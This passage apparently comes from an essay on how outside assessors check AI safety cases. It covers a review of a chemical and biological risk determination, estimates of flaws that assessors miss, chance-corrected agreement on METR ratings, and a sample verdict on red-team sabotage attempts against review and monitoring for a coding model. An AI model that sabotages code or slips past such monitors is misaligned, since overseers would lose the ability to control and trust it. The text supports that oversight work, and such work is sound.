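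An assessor can make a judgement easier to check by giving the figures behind it. In September 2026, outside reviewers used public evidence to assess whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could replace the scarce experts needed for a novel chemical or biological weapon. Their *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agreed with Anthropic that the model probably couldn't, but criticised the company for relying on the subjective judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts. The reviewers also suspected weak elicitation in a test involving RNA sequences. People were meant to spend up to two or three hours on the task, while the model was allowed a million tokens, worth $50 at a related model's price. The reviewers estimated that people had received 2 to 10 times the model's resources.

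At the quoted wages of $150 to $250 an hour, two to three hours cost $300 to $750, which is 6 to 15 times $50. The model also had access to a graphics processor, which may explain the lower estimate. Either way, a reader can redo the sum, find the step in dispute, and see that it doesn't undermine the concern about elicitation.

None of these examples measures how often a competent assessor misses a serious flaw. The review of DeepMind's scheming case came a little closer because its assessors first read the case separately, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one team and one case.

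A proper experiment would give many assessors the same safety case, with known flaws planted in it, and record which flaws each person found. In a real assessment nobody knows the number of flaws, but two assessors who work separately can estimate it from the overlap between their lists. Suppose one finds 12 serious flaws, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second assessor found half of the first one's flaws. If that assessor finds about half of all flaws, the total is

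$$N \approx \frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20$$

Together they found 16, so about four remain. This estimate assumes that the assessors work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. If some flaws are hard for everyone to find, as omissions often are, both assessors will miss them and the estimate will be too low.

Agreement on ratings needs a correction for chance. In its review of the 3 March version, METR rated its agreement with 15 claims. It chose "agree" for ten, "mostly agree" for four and "uncertain" for one. Two assessors who handed out ratings at random in those proportions would match on

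$$\frac{10^2 + 4^2 + 1^2}{15^2} = 52\%$$

of the claims. Suppose that two real assessors matched on 80%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for a perfect match, would be

$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.58$$

so the agreement is less impressive than 80% sounds. METR publishes one rating for each claim, so outsiders can't calculate this for its reviews. It would cost little for two members of a team to rate every claim separately before discussing them, and to publish both sets of ratings.

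### A model verdict

The following verdict is about the invented company that wants its staff to use a new coding model. It has separate findings on whether the claim is true and whether the case supports it.

> This verdict covers the safety case dated 9 February for version 3.1 of the model, which 2,000 employees would use for coding from 1 March. The agreed criterion is that fewer than 1 in 100 sabotage attempts get past review and monitoring. The assessor read the full case, all test logs and a random 300 of the 9,000 trial transcripts, but not the training data. The assessor also ran one sabotage attempt on each of 600 varied Python tasks, and one of the 600 succeeded. The evidence supports the claim for Python at 95% confidence. Nobody tested sabotage attempts in the low-level code that runs on the company's chips. The claim is probably true there too, because two engineers check every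 line, but the case does not show it. Employees should not use the model for that code until someone runs those tests. This verdict lapses on 1 September, or sooner if the model gains internet access, the monitor changes or another flaw gets through.
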